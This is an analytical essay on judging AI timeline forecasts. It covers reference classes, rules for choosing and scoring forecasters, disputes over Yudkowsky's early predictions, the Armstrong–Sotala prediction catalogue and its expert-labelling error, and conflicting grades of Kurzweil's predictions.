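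Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that accounts of probability other than the frequency account either face a version of the reference class problem or give very little guidance. Some philosophers had treated it as a problem only for people who define probability as a frequency. Hájek's answer was to treat conditional probabilities as basic. On this view, John Smith has one chance of reaching sixty-one given that he is an Englishman of fifty and another given that he has tuberculosis, and there is no further fact about his chance "as such". Likewise, "Kokotajlo is a better forecaster than Erdil" is incomplete until we say which statements we are comparing, when they were made, and what they were about.

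People arguing about AI ran into the problem as early as October 2005. In a mailing-list thread called *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, one participant suggested collecting every case in which somebody had predicted an event and said that nothing else was similar to it. The share of those events that happened would give a rough probability for the next one. This is an outside view, an estimate based on how similar cases turned out rather than on the details of the case at hand. Another participant replied that if the class of similar cases isn't obvious, "you can't make one up and call that an 'outside view'".

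A longer exchange followed on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. A user called taw argued that belief in the Singularity, roughly an intelligence explosion, belongs in the same class as all other beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have supposedly never come true. The economist Robin Hanson had instead classed the Singularity with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Each of these brought faster growth, and Hanson extrapolated that the next would have a doubling time of one to two weeks. Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, called this "reference class tennis" and proposed his own class, which contained the origin of life and the beginning of human design. He argued that each class leads to a different forecast, and that after the event everyone will be able to say which class was right.

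Yudkowsky accepted outside views where there are many similar cases. Japanese students in one experiment expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, which is when they said they usually finished. The new essay was as similar to their past essays as those were to each other, and he thought self-improving AI had no comparable set of past cases. Hanson answered in the comments that he had never tried to settle the argument with a single extrapolation. He suggested comparing how reliable each side's concepts had been in the past.

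Yudkowsky's test also helps in choosing predictors. People who answer the same Metaculus question in the same month form something like a single reference class, but Herbert Simon in 1965 and Daniel Kokotajlo in 2023 do not, because they had very different evidence and were predicting somewhat different events.

### Whom each rule admits or drops

One way to avoid picking favorites is to start from a list that somebody else drew up, as Dan Luu did in *futurist predictions*. A conference's list of participants would work too. Such a list includes people whose forecasts were dull or forgotten, but it omits outsiders who turned out to be right. The compiler must not have known how the forecasts would turn out, so a magazine's 2026 list of people who saw AI coming would be useless.

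A cut-off date for statements keeps people from getting credit for evidence that others didn't have. A cut-off at the end of 2019 includes Simon, I. J. Good and Ray Kurzweil but excludes the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil. A cut-off at the end of 2023 includes all six people, but the three who forecast in 2023 had seen ChatGPT and Simon had not, so it makes sense to rank those three separately as a cohort (people who forecast in the same period).

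A minimum horizon is meant to exclude easy short-range forecasts, but it can also exclude people for expecting AGI soon, which is the belief in dispute. If a scorer admitted only forecasts of dates at least ten years away, Cotra's 13 years and Erdil's 40 in the 2023 discussion would pass, but Kokotajlo's 4 would fail. It is fairer to select forecasts by how long ago they were made, whatever date they named. The minimum horizon then becomes another limit on how recently a forecast can have been made.

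Requiring an explicit probability makes scoring much easier, but it excludes nearly everyone who made predictions before the surveys and forecasting sites existed. It would rule out Simon's predictions and Kurzweil's date of 2029. I. J. Good's "more probable than not" is a borderline case. Turing's 70% was a questioner's success rate, not his own confidence in the prediction. A ranking under this rule would mostly cover people active in the last twenty years or so. Scorers who want to include older predictors have to convert bare dates into probabilities.

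Counting every statement separately gives more weight to people who publish more. Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project revise their timelines roughly every quarter, but those revisions share most of their assumptions, so four revisions are not four independent tests. Counting one entry per person is better, but joint work is still a problem. *AI 2027* had five authors with different medians, and entering its headline year once for each author would count one scenario as five people's forecasts.

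If each person gets one entry, the scorer has to choose which statement to use. People make their first forecast with the least help from events, but scoring it holds them to views they may have dropped decades ago. Scoring the last one rewards late changes of mind, such as Erdil's move to 2040. Scoring every revision, weighted by how long it stood, uses the most information, but few people have left a complete record. A reasonable compromise is to use the latest statement each person had made by a common date.

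People who said "centuries" or "never" are easy to leave out by accident, because their answers don't fit in a spreadsheet column for the year. Hanson, for example, arrived at about 300 years by asking researchers how far their fields had come toward human level. In the comments on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022), Paul Christiano called that method crazy. Melanie Mitchell, who studies analogy, had estimated 5% progress in twenty years. Christiano tried ten of the letter puzzles used in analogy research on an OpenAI model, and it got nine right.

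Leaving such people out can change a ranking a lot. Suppose someone said at the start of 2012 that AGI was 300 years away. Under the wide conversion rule described earlier, that forecast put over 99.9% probability on "no AGI by the end of 2026", so it would be at or near the top of any table published now. If AGI arrives in 2028 or 2029, the same forecast scores about −12 bits. A comparison without the long-timeline people therefore omits the current leaders for as long as AGI has not arrived. If AGI arrives early, it omits the worst forecasts, which makes the short-timeline people look less good by comparison than they should.

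### Who goes missing

These rules apply only to forecasts that somebody can find. Most people who have guessed a date for AGI did so in conversation or in something nobody kept. The forecasts we remember tend to have been famous or extreme, which can make forecasters as a group look worse or better than they were. Simon's prediction has survived partly because it was so wrong, but if AGI arrived, obscure forecasts that had been correct would become easy to find.

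Others chose not to publish their views. Many AI researchers who lived through the boom and bust of the 1980s reportedly avoided predictions because they feared raising expectations again. More recently, some people who expected AGI soon presumably kept quiet to protect their reputations or to avoid encouraging a race. A scorer can't add these people afterward. Nobody can check a claim to have privately expected AGI in 2027, and people who privately expected it in 2020 have no reason to come forward.

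Refusing to name a year can be reasonable, but it also protects a person's reputation, because critics have no embarrassing date to quote. It would be wrong to score someone who has only ever said that AGI is "possible, and important" as having forecast badly, or to treat their lack of misses as a good record. The best a scorer can do is list such people as having made no usable forecast.

### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

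The best test of these rules is a dispute about Eliezer Yudkowsky's record. In April 2022 he published an essay that treated extinction from AI as nearly certain, and it alarmed many readers. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's risk estimates more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time. He supported this with a list of dramatic predictions that he thought Yudkowsky had made with too much confidence.

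Garfinkel considered two of Yudkowsky's forecasts fairly clear-cut. At least until 1999, Yudkowsky argued that transformative nanotechnology would probably come suddenly, "no later than 2010", and would lead to human extinction by default. Garfinkel understood this to be a large part of why the institute that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was founded. The institute at first planned to build a superintelligence before nanotechnology arrived. In 2001, Yudkowsky expected his small team to build an AI that would "reach transhumanity" between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. That year the institute was also promoting Flare, a new programming language for the project, which it said could solve problems no other language realistically could. As late as 2005, Yudkowsky still seemed to believe that a very small and brilliant team could build such an AI.

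The other examples are more disputable. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky's typical scenario was a small team in a basement that finds some deep insights and writes an AI able to reprogram itself, using little computing power and giving the rest of the world hardly any warning. Garfinkel thought that the huge amount of computing power and data behind modern AI counted heavily against this. He also thought that Yudkowsky's arguments for AI risk in the early 2010s had important gaps, although Yudkowsky recalled putting the chance of doom at around 50% then. The list continues to 2016, but Yudkowsky's later statements belong in the comparison between him and Cotra.

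Only the 2001 prediction is a dated forecast of superhuman AI. Yudkowsky later explained that his real guess had been about 2008 to 2015, and that he had widened the range until an earlier or later date seemed unlikely. If we take that to mean a 10% chance of arrival after 2020, the forecast scores −3.3 bits. Treated as a bare date of 2009, it scores −2.8 under the wide conversion rule, while a forecast of 2041 made at the same time would score −0.3. The prediction was a clear miss, but it is only one forecast. Yudkowsky also once called 2005 a "target date" that he might reach with $100 million a year, but he explicitly denied that it was a projection and nobody gave him the money, so it would be a mistake to count 2005 as his forecast.

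The critics' most obvious objection was that Yudkowsky was only about twenty when he made the nanotechnology prediction and has since disavowed his early work. Garfinkel admitted that using the prediction might be unfair, but he thought it resembled Yudkowsky's current view closely enough to be informative. In later comments he rejected a comparison with a silly high-school essay, because very few young people found an organization to prevent an extinction they expect within about ten years. I think the objection has more force for scoring than for judging character. A scorer can reasonably ignore everything said before a certain age or year, such as 25 or 2003, but only if the same rule applies to everyone, because predictors who choose their own starting dates can easily leave out their worst misses.

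Cherry-picking was a more serious problem, which Garfinkel acknowledged. He wrote that a full review would surely give a better impression of Yudkowsky, and that there was about a 50% chance he would want to correct something in the post. He argued that cherry-picking is fair when someone is already highly respected and often points to their own successes. That may justify publishing the misses, but misses alone don't show Yudkowsky's average accuracy.

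The post also drew a comparative conclusion without a comparison group. One commenter argued that most people without a mixed record like Yudkowsky's have no record of big claims, and that Garfinkel's method favors those who are "quieter and say fewer useful things". The method also favors people who adjust their reported views toward everyone else's over people who report what their own reasoning suggests. Garfinkel replied that being an unusually original thinker is different from having unusually reliable probabilities. Both points seem right, but a ranking of forecasts can measure only reliability.

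A comparison group would have made Yudkowsky's record look somewhat less unusual. In the same 1999 passage, he reported that Eric Drexler, who had popularized nanotechnology, was giving a ballpark date of 2013. Next to Drexler's date, Yudkowsky's guess of 2010 doesn't look eccentric, though his near-certainty of disaster still might. Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, had praised Cyc, a project to give computers common sense by writing it down by hand. Garfinkel called Cyc a clear dead end.

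Garfinkel later listed changes he would make to the post. He would either defend the claim about deference properly or drop it and present the post as some evidence about reliability. He would also narrow his criticism of the argument for a sudden takeoff, and add caveats to the 2016 example or remove it. He explained how he had found the examples, which the post hadn't done. He had read old papers and mailing lists, formed the impression that a dramatic and overconfident belief had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career, and then picked the cases that came to mind first. He still thought the record suggested a bias toward dramatic predictions. That seems fair for the early years, but he chose the examples to illustrate his impression, so they can't also test it.

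### Claiming a record without scored forecasts

A month before Garfinkel's post, Jotto999 had criticized Yudkowsky for boasting about a forecasting record that didn't exist. Jotto999's post originally said Yudkowsky had "claimed" to have a great record. Kokotajlo objected that the quotations didn't show this, and Jotto999 changed the word to "implied".

Kokotajlo thought someone could believe their AGI forecasts were better than Metaculus's without claiming a better record. He believed this of his own forecasts, but admitted that he didn't have much of a record and that the AGI questions wouldn't resolve for years. He thought it reasonable for outsiders to trust Metaculus over him or Yudkowsky in the meantime.

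Part of the quarrel was about Gato, a DeepMind system that could both handle language and play games. When it appeared, Metaculus forecasters moved their dates for a related question much earlier, and Yudkowsky mocked them for being late. David Johnston, one of those forecasters, moved his date from 2034 to 2026. He explained that he had mainly doubted whether anyone would bother to combine those abilities in one system, not whether it was possible, so a critic who looked only at his dates would have misunderstood his mistake.

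Without scored forecasts, people instead asked whose general picture had held up better. Zack M. Davis noted that Hanson had expected AI to use Cyc well before it could use ordinary human writing, an expectation that language models have clearly refuted. But Davis warned that judging who was "less surprised" is too subjective to count as a track record. Christiano thought Yudkowsky had done better than Hanson on how far AI would get and the value of general methods, but worse on whether a tiny team could take over the world, since the leading projects already cost billions.

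Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that OpenAI had only about 30 people when it released GPT-2 and perhaps 60 when it released GPT-3. He expected teams of ten to keep advancing the state of the art. Ten months later, Davis counted 290 names on the list of contributors to GPT-4. Habryka accepted this as evidence against his view and said he had already been moving away from it. This exchange was more informative than most of the argument about 2008 because Habryka's claim was specific enough to test.

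### The chart that had Bostrom predicting 2004

A scorer who picks the right people can still ruin the comparison by copying down their forecasts carelessly. In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a post on The Technium from around 2007, the writer Kevin Kelly suggested that people tend to predict that exciting technologies will arrive just in time for them to see. Pattie Maes of MIT had noticed this among colleagues who hoped to upload their minds, but she hadn't kept her data, so Kelly and a researcher gathered every Singularity prediction they could find and plotted the dates against the predictors' birth dates. In half the cases, the predictor would live to see the Singularity, assuming a lifespan of 100 years.

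The chart listed 2004 as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's prediction. A LessWrong commenter who knew several of the people on the chart complained that Bostrom had spread his probability broadly over the twenty-first century and left a good deal of it for later. Yudkowsky's entry of 2005 was the low end of a range. Marvin Minsky's was 2070, although he had also said "5 to 500" years. The search seemed to have missed people who didn't use the word "Singularity", including Turing and Good.

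An error like Bostrom's can outweigh everything else in a ranking. Suppose somebody in January 2000 gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the next hundred years, spread evenly, and left the other 50% for later or never. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, that forecast scores −0.2 bits. If a scorer records the same forecast as "2004", it scores −6.3 bits under the wide conversion rule and about −30 under the narrow one.

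Kelly's pattern also didn't appear in a larger collection of predictions. If people predicted that AI would arrive just within their own lifetimes, older people should predict shorter waits. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted wait, which is practically zero, and concludes that the law probably doesn't hold for human-level AI.

### Rules to fix before scoring

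A scorer can settle the following before calculating anything:

1. Take the names from a list that somebody made for another purpose, without knowing who would turn out to be right.
2. Pick a common date and use each person's latest public, written statement as of that date, however near or far the year they named. Apply any exemption for youthful or disowned statements to everyone.
3. Rank people only against others who forecast in the same period.
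4. Give each person one entry. Joint work gets one entry for the group, unless its members published their own numbers.
5. Copy out the exact event, any conditions and the whole range or distribution. Mark every forecast that needed converting from a bare date.
6. Keep people who said "centuries" or "never", and give every outcome a minimum probability, such as the 0.1% that Metaculus uses.
7. Publish the names of people on the list who made no usable forecast, and don't count them as right or wrong.

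## Catalogues of dated predictions since the 1950s

The broadest reference class is everyone who has put a date on human-level AI. According to Zhang and colleagues, AI Impacts, a research project on the effects of such AI, had counted about 1,300 public predictions of varying quality by 2018. The best-known catalogue has only 95. Its compilers concluded from a misread spreadsheet that experts' dates look no different from anyone else's. They also concluded that people tend to put AI about twenty years away, a claim that is weaker than it sounds.

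### How 257 statements became 95 dates

The Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature for predictions about AI since 1950. Armstrong and Sotala analyzed the resulting database in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). It held 257 predictions, defined loosely enough to include an argument that computers can't think because they have no bodies. Only 95 gave something like a date for human-level AI.

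Few of those 95 predictions were easy to compare, so Stuart Armstrong read extracts and reduced each prediction to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median answer from a group of experts. Some people had dated only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, such as a childlike machine or a superintelligence. He did not adjust those dates, because the list had about equal numbers of each kind.

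These rules still left a lot to Armstrong's judgment, and he said he had to interpret phrases such as "during this century" case by case. For example, I. J. Good stated in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would probably come within the twentieth century. The predicted date is 1982 if that means the midpoint of a range from 1965 to 2000, or 2000 if it is a deadline.

### The twenty-year cluster

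Armstrong and Sotala calculated that 34 of the 95 predicted dates (36%) were 16 to 25 years away when the predictions were made. The usual explanation is that predictors choose dates about twenty years away because that is soon enough to make their work seem important, but far enough off that they will have retired before anyone can call the date wrong. Armstrong and Sotala called the cluster weak evidence that experts prefer such dates. Most of the dates fell outside it, and experts often disagreed by fifty years.

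They had expected poor forecasts because research on expert judgment suggests that experts do well on repetitive tasks where they soon find out whether they were right. People who forecast human-level AI may go a whole career without learning whether their forecasts were right.

The dataset also allowed a more direct test of Kelly's Maes-Garreau law than the correlation with age. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's lifespan for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. Armstrong's earlier blog post *AI timeline predictions* gave a count of 6 out of 37. Neither count has a baseline, but if the dates had been spread evenly over the thirty years on each side of the expected death, about 18% would have fallen in that window by chance, so 22% is unremarkable. AI Impacts suggests that the law may still hold for predictions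 about mind uploading, which would save the predictor's life more directly than human-level AI would.

### A misread column

Armstrong and Sotala reported 62 predictions by experts and 33 by non-experts. Among the experts' dates, 34% were 16 to 25 years away, compared with 39% of the non-experts', and the graphs for the two groups looked almost identical. Armstrong and Sotala suspected that both groups used the same mental shortcuts. A Springer volume republished the paper in 2015 as *How we're predicting AI*, and its abstract still described expert and non-expert predictions as indistinguishable.

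The following year, Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public dataset didn't record who was an expert. The analysis had apparently used a column about how each person arrived at their date. One of the column's eight categories was "expert authority", which seems to have meant that the date rested on an expert's intuition, the predictor's own or someone else's. Exactly 62 predictions had that label. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the finding was based on an error.

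AI researchers who backed up their dates with a model or an argument had therefore counted as non-experts. Ray Kurzweil, Good and the roboticists Hans Moravec and Rodney Brooks appeared in both groups. The AI theorist Marcus Hutter was labelled a non-expert, and the journalist Brad Darrach an expert. Katja Grace found only about ten obviously doubtful labels among the 95, so the groups probably differed somewhat in expertise, but not enough for us to learn much about experts by comparing them.

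Grouping people by what they worked on gives different results. Grace's post includes new percentages from Armstrong for four groups, and AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives their median dates. "AGI researchers" here are people working specifically on general intelligence.

| Group | Statements since 2000 | Median date, statements since 2000 | 10–25 years ahead, all statements | Over 75 years ahead, all statements |
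|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

The groups are so small that a few more names could easily change the medians for futurists and others. Still, the twenty-year cluster seems to come mostly from AGI researchers and futurists. Half of the "others", the group here closest to the public, put AI more than 75 years away.

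### What AI Impacts changed

The medians in the table come from a dataset that AI Impacts cleaned up. It removed survey results, duplicates, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years. It also added predictions that the original search had missed, for a total of 65 entries.

AI Impacts also read the statements differently. It recorded the earliest year by which a person had said, in effect, that AI was more likely than not, and the latest year by which they had said it was less likely than not, instead of a single median. "AI in about 2045" gives 2045 for both. "No AI by 2080" gives only the second date, and Good's sentence of 1965 gives 2000 for the first. The median dates were 2037 for "more likely than not" and 2033 for "less likely than not", a few years later than the median of 2030 under Armstrong's method. This approach can also mislead, because it records somebody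 who says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 as predicting 3000.

The original list sometimes recorded only one side of a disagreement. Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, but the list counted only Kurzweil's position as a prediction. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives this example and argues that early dates are also more likely to be published, because they make for more exciting books and more urgent warnings. Public statements gave earlier dates than surveys of similar people did, and a rough estimate puts the difference at less than a decade.

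The other distortion AI Impacts tried to measure comes from who enters the field. People who expect quick progress are more likely to become AI researchers, and more likely still to work on AGI. *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treated the gaps between groups' predictions as the most this effect could explain. The gap was about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more between AI researchers and everyone else. The paper concluded that the collected predictions were probably too early "by roughly decades", but acknowledged that AGI researchers might have known more.

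That explanation looks much better now than it did then. The AGI researchers' median of 2033 matches the Metaculus forecasters' median in February 2026. If AGI arrives around then, adding a decade or two to the researchers' dates to correct for optimism will have made them less accurate.

### What Simon, Good and Minsky wrote

The most famous failed predictions in these catalogues come from the 1960s. In a review of early forecasts for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) looked up the originals and found that popular accounts had often exaggerated them.

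Herbert Simon's prediction that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years is usually dated 1965, which makes his deadline 1985. But Simon had already made the prediction in a 1960 essay, so the deadline was 1980. The essay was about how companies would divide work between people and machines. Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which they had a comparative advantage, such as work on rough ground, some kinds of problem-solving, and services provided face to face. Langlois (2002) finds in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* that the essay's predictions about this division held up remarkably well.

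Luke Muehlhauser doubts, given this context, that Simon was predicting anything like HLMI. But under comparative advantage, even if machines are better than people at every job, it can still be economical to use them where their lead is largest and leave the rest to people. Simon explicitly separated what machines would be able to do from what it would make economic sense to have them do, and his claim about ability was wrong. The context does show that he wasn't predicting mass unemployment by 1980.

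Good made at least four forecasts. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range of roughly 1972 to 1989. The guess assumed that one would be built within a century, which he thought likely. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he named 1978 but allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case machines would be "merely fantastically useful". He made his statement about the twentieth century in 1965, and by 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years.

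Good's three forecasts with a central date put the machine 20, 16 and 24 years away. They stayed within the famous range for more than a decade, while the predicted date moved fifteen years later. His 1965 forecast was the most cautious. If "more probable than not" meant 60%, it received a penalty of 1.3 bits when the century ended without such a machine. By then, the penalty for Simon's date, converted with the wide spread described earlier, was about 2.3 bits.

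Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines and the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". He gave no year, but a generation is at most about thirty years, so the prediction had failed by the late 1990s. His 1961 statement that machines "may" surpass us within our lifetime was too weak to count as a forecast.

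A more extreme prediction attributed to Minsky is probably not his. In a *Life* magazine article about a robot called Shakey, Darrach (1970) quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Other researchers complained that the article contained invented quotations. The article also misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and described a machine that could explore the Moon for months, although the real one could barely get down a straight corridor. A careful catalogue would leave the quotation out or mark it as disputed.

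### How many people agreed with them

Most early papers on AI gave no timeline, and Muehlhauser suspects that skeptics had less reason than optimists to write about the subject. He did find several skeptics, including Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and John Pierce of Bell Labs. Shannon, who had attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop where AI research is usually said to have begun, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than us were "a long way in the future", if they came at all. At a 1961 panel discussion, John McCarthy, who had organized the workshop, said that Pierce's picture of computing was almost completely false. Pierce answered that he was "not at all converted". When Minsky offered to bet on what an existing IBM computer could eventually do, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait.

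The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a long attack on the field's methods in 1965. Muehlhauser had expected it to be poor but found it largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Muehlhauser guesses that he might have believed the optimists after a few hours talking to them in the 1960s, but that a week of serious study would have brought his view closer to Shannon's and Pierce's.

A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists is the best evidence of how common the optimism was. Asked when computers would show adult human-level intelligence, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. If nothing before the end of 2022 qualifies, about three in five expected it too soon. But the largest group hasn't been proved wrong. That is a much better record than the catalogue suggests, since all six of its predictions from before 1980 gave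 waits of less than thirty years.

The catalogue also leaves out people who thought AI was impossible. Armstrong noticed that no prediction from before the 1990s looked more than fifty years ahead. His explanation was that early skeptics tended to say "never", while later ones said "in a century or two" and so appeared on the graph.

The search found only three individual predictions made between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. The excitement of the early 1980s produced few dates for AGI because it was mostly about "expert systems", programs that captured specialists' knowledge of a narrow subject. Of the 65 entries in the AI Impacts version, Muehlhauser traced 18 to a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s and 23 to interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Many of the 65 therefore came from people who read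 the same mailing lists or answered the same questions, and a search of other social circles might have found quite different dates.

### Why every date so far is a miss

By 2012, 15 of the 95 predicted dates had passed, and all 15 predictions had failed. No other result was possible, because every date that passes before AGI arrives is a miss. A hit rate calculated today is therefore zero, and it covers only the people who expected AGI soonest, since predictions with later dates can't fail yet.

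If ten people in 2000 had each predicted a different year for AGI, at ten-year intervals from 2005 to 2095, three would have missed by the end of 2026 and none would have been right, so the group would look far too optimistic. If AGI then arrived in 2035, one person would have been right, three too early and six too late. The group would have been too pessimistic overall, but the hit rate in 2026 could not have shown this.

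The real catalogue, though known for its failed predictions, could turn out the same way. Its median date was 2030 under Armstrong's method, so if AGI arrives in 2028, more than half of its predictions will have been too late.

Armstrong and Sotala also thought that recent predictions probably suffered from the same errors as the 15 failures, because the predicted waits for AI in the failures looked much like those in the full set. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this doesn't follow. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person said AI was 10 years away, another said 20 and a third said 30. By the end of 2010, six of the nine dates have passed. Three of those six predictions are ten-year, two are twenty-year and one is thirty-year, although people made equal numbers of each. Short waits are overrepresented among failures,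 so if the failures look like the full set, older and newer predictions must differ.

It is better to compare old and new predictions directly, as AI Impacts did. It found that predictions from before and after 2000 put AGI a similar number of years away, with differences small enough to be chance. The exception was the six predictions from before 1980, which all gave waits shorter than the overall median of thirty years. The chance of that would be only 1.6% if they had come from the same distribution as the rest.

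### Twenty years away, in 2026

If people keep AGI about twenty years away, their predicted dates should get one year later every year. Many recent forecasts have moved earlier instead. In 2023 Ege Erdil's median was 40 years away. On Patel's podcast of 27 November 2026 it was 2040, about 14 years away. The Metaculus forecasters' median was 7 years away in February 2026, and the AI Futures Project expects its Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. None of these forecasts is in the old range of about twenty years, and Erdil's median went from above that range to below it.

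Surveys of larger groups still give dates roughly twenty years away. Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 and got a 50% chance by 2047, which was 24 years away. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave 2050 in spring 2026, also 24 years away, assuming AGI comes this century. The researchers' date had been 13 years later in the 2022 survey, well outside that range. Such a large change in about a year looks much more like a response to new AI systems than a fixed preference for twenty years.

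Even a forecast that always puts AGI twenty years away can be reasonable. Someone who thinks AGI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, and learns nothing that changes this, will always have a median of twenty years, because 0.966 to the power of 20 is about one half. They would incur a modest penalty of one bit for every twenty years without AGI. They would be wrong to keep the same 3.4% if evidence of faster or slower progress accumulated.

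Some older forecasts also predicted a short wait for AGI, and some of these were badly wrong. According to Moravec, McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. So forecasts aren't more reliable just because they have become shorter. Unlike McCarthy, though, today's forecasters can check their shorter-range predictions against systems that already do much of the work in question.

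Some of the twenty-year forecasts may still prove correct. If AGI arrives in 2030, a forecast of "16 to 25 years" will have been right if it was made between 2005 and 2014, when many of the catalogue's forecasts were made. The similar forecasts that Simon and Good made about half a century earlier will still have been wrong.

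## Scorecards of individual futurists

Nobody can confirm a predicted date for AGI until AGI arrives, but many of the people who gave such dates also made other predictions, and many of those have come due. Several graders have worked out how often a few famous futurists were right. The graders' results vary widely, from 7% to 86% for Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and author who expects human-level AI by 2029.

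### Kurzweil's score, from 86% to 7%

The 86% is Kurzweil's own figure, which the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis repeated in an article that Luu quotes. Kurzweil counted 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct" because they were off by only a year or two. Without those 12, the figure would be 78%. Diamandis had a stake in the number because he and Kurzweil had founded Singularity University, which charged $15,000 for nine days of executive training. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* points out that Kurzweil's ventures depend on the credibility of his vision.

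Diamandis cited a Wikipedia list of predictions as evidence, so Luu graded that list as it stood when the article appeared. He found 4 correct out of 59, or 7 out of 62 if some arguable cases count. He mostly read the predictions literally, and he required both parts of a two-part prediction to be true. For example, Kurzweil expected people in 2009 to use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu accepted only the books, so the prediction failed. He also failed predictions that came true late.

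Some of Luu's other choices are harder to defend. Kurzweil had predicted that by 2009 a $1,000 computer would perform a trillion calculations per second. Luu agreed that this was technically true but left it out because he thinks the measure is too silly to use. He left out three more predictions without looking them up, reasoning that Kurzweil's accuracy was so low that they didn't matter. Still, counting all four as correct would only have raised the score to 8 out of 63, or 13%.

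Stuart Armstrong, who had also worked on the catalogue of 95 AI dates, had volunteers do the grading instead. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), he took 172 predictions about 2009 from Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Nine people rated them as true, weakly true, weakly false or false, or said they couldn't decide. A second group, from a volunteering site called Youtopia, did the same. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 predictions about 2019 and 34 volunteers, whom he told to judge the world as it was in 2019. The scale gave partial credit for near misses, but anything that arrived in 2020 came too late to count.

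| Who graded | Predictions | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 | 86% | 14% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, for 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers, for 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, for 2019 | 105 | about 24% | about 66% |
| Luu | 59 | 7% | 93% |

Luu objected to reporting the volunteers' percentages as shares of all the ratings they gave. About 12% of the ratings for 2019 were "true", but when he averaged the ratings for each prediction and rounded, only 3 of the 105 predictions came out as true. He argued that the pooled figure was meaningless because volunteers had skipped whichever predictions they liked. That is a fair complaint about the 2009 ratings, since most of those volunteers graded less than half the list. It matters little for 2019, because only 4 of the 34 volunteers had skipped predictions this way,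 and Armstrong found that leaving them out left the results the same to two significant figures. Averaging is also biased, because the result rounds to "true" only if nearly everyone agrees. It lowers the share of outright failures too, from about half of the ratings to 32 of the 105 predictions.

### One prediction, two verdicts

Kurzweil's prediction about privacy in 2019 passed with one set of graders and failed with another. In the version Armstrong's volunteers saw, people would try to protect their privacy with near-unbreakable encryption, but privacy would remain a major political and social issue, with practically every move a person made stored in a database. The volunteers gave it an average score of 1.4, on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false), which placed it second out of 105 predictions. Armstrong thought the prediction was far from obvious in 1999.

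The Wikipedia list has a stronger version, in which monitoring of public places and workplaces is ubiquitous and "all actions are recorded permanently". Luu marked it wrong because it was true only of some public spaces in some countries. Both verdicts are reasonable given the wording each grader saw. The wording also differed for the volunteers' top-rated prediction, that the human underclass would still be an issue. In the list Luu graded, the prediction is instead that the basic needs of the underclass are met, which is plainly false.

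A futurist's score also depends on how the grader divides the text into predictions. One volunteer for *Assessing Kurzweil* had to rate two closely linked sentences as separate predictions. In the first, Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and the volunteer marked it false. In the second, he predicted that local roads would still be mostly conventional, which was true. The two sentences score 50% if counted separately and zero if counted as a single prediction. Splitting can also lower a score. The 34 volunteers were unanimous that five of the 2019 predictions were false, and all five were about virtual reality, so Kurzweil lost five points for what was largely one mistake.

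### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity. The economist Tyler Cowen had asked how good past thinkers were at predicting the future, without selecting those who are famous for getting big things right. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) is Karnofsky's answer, based on a study he commissioned from Arb Research. *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech 2022) is Arb's own report on the study.

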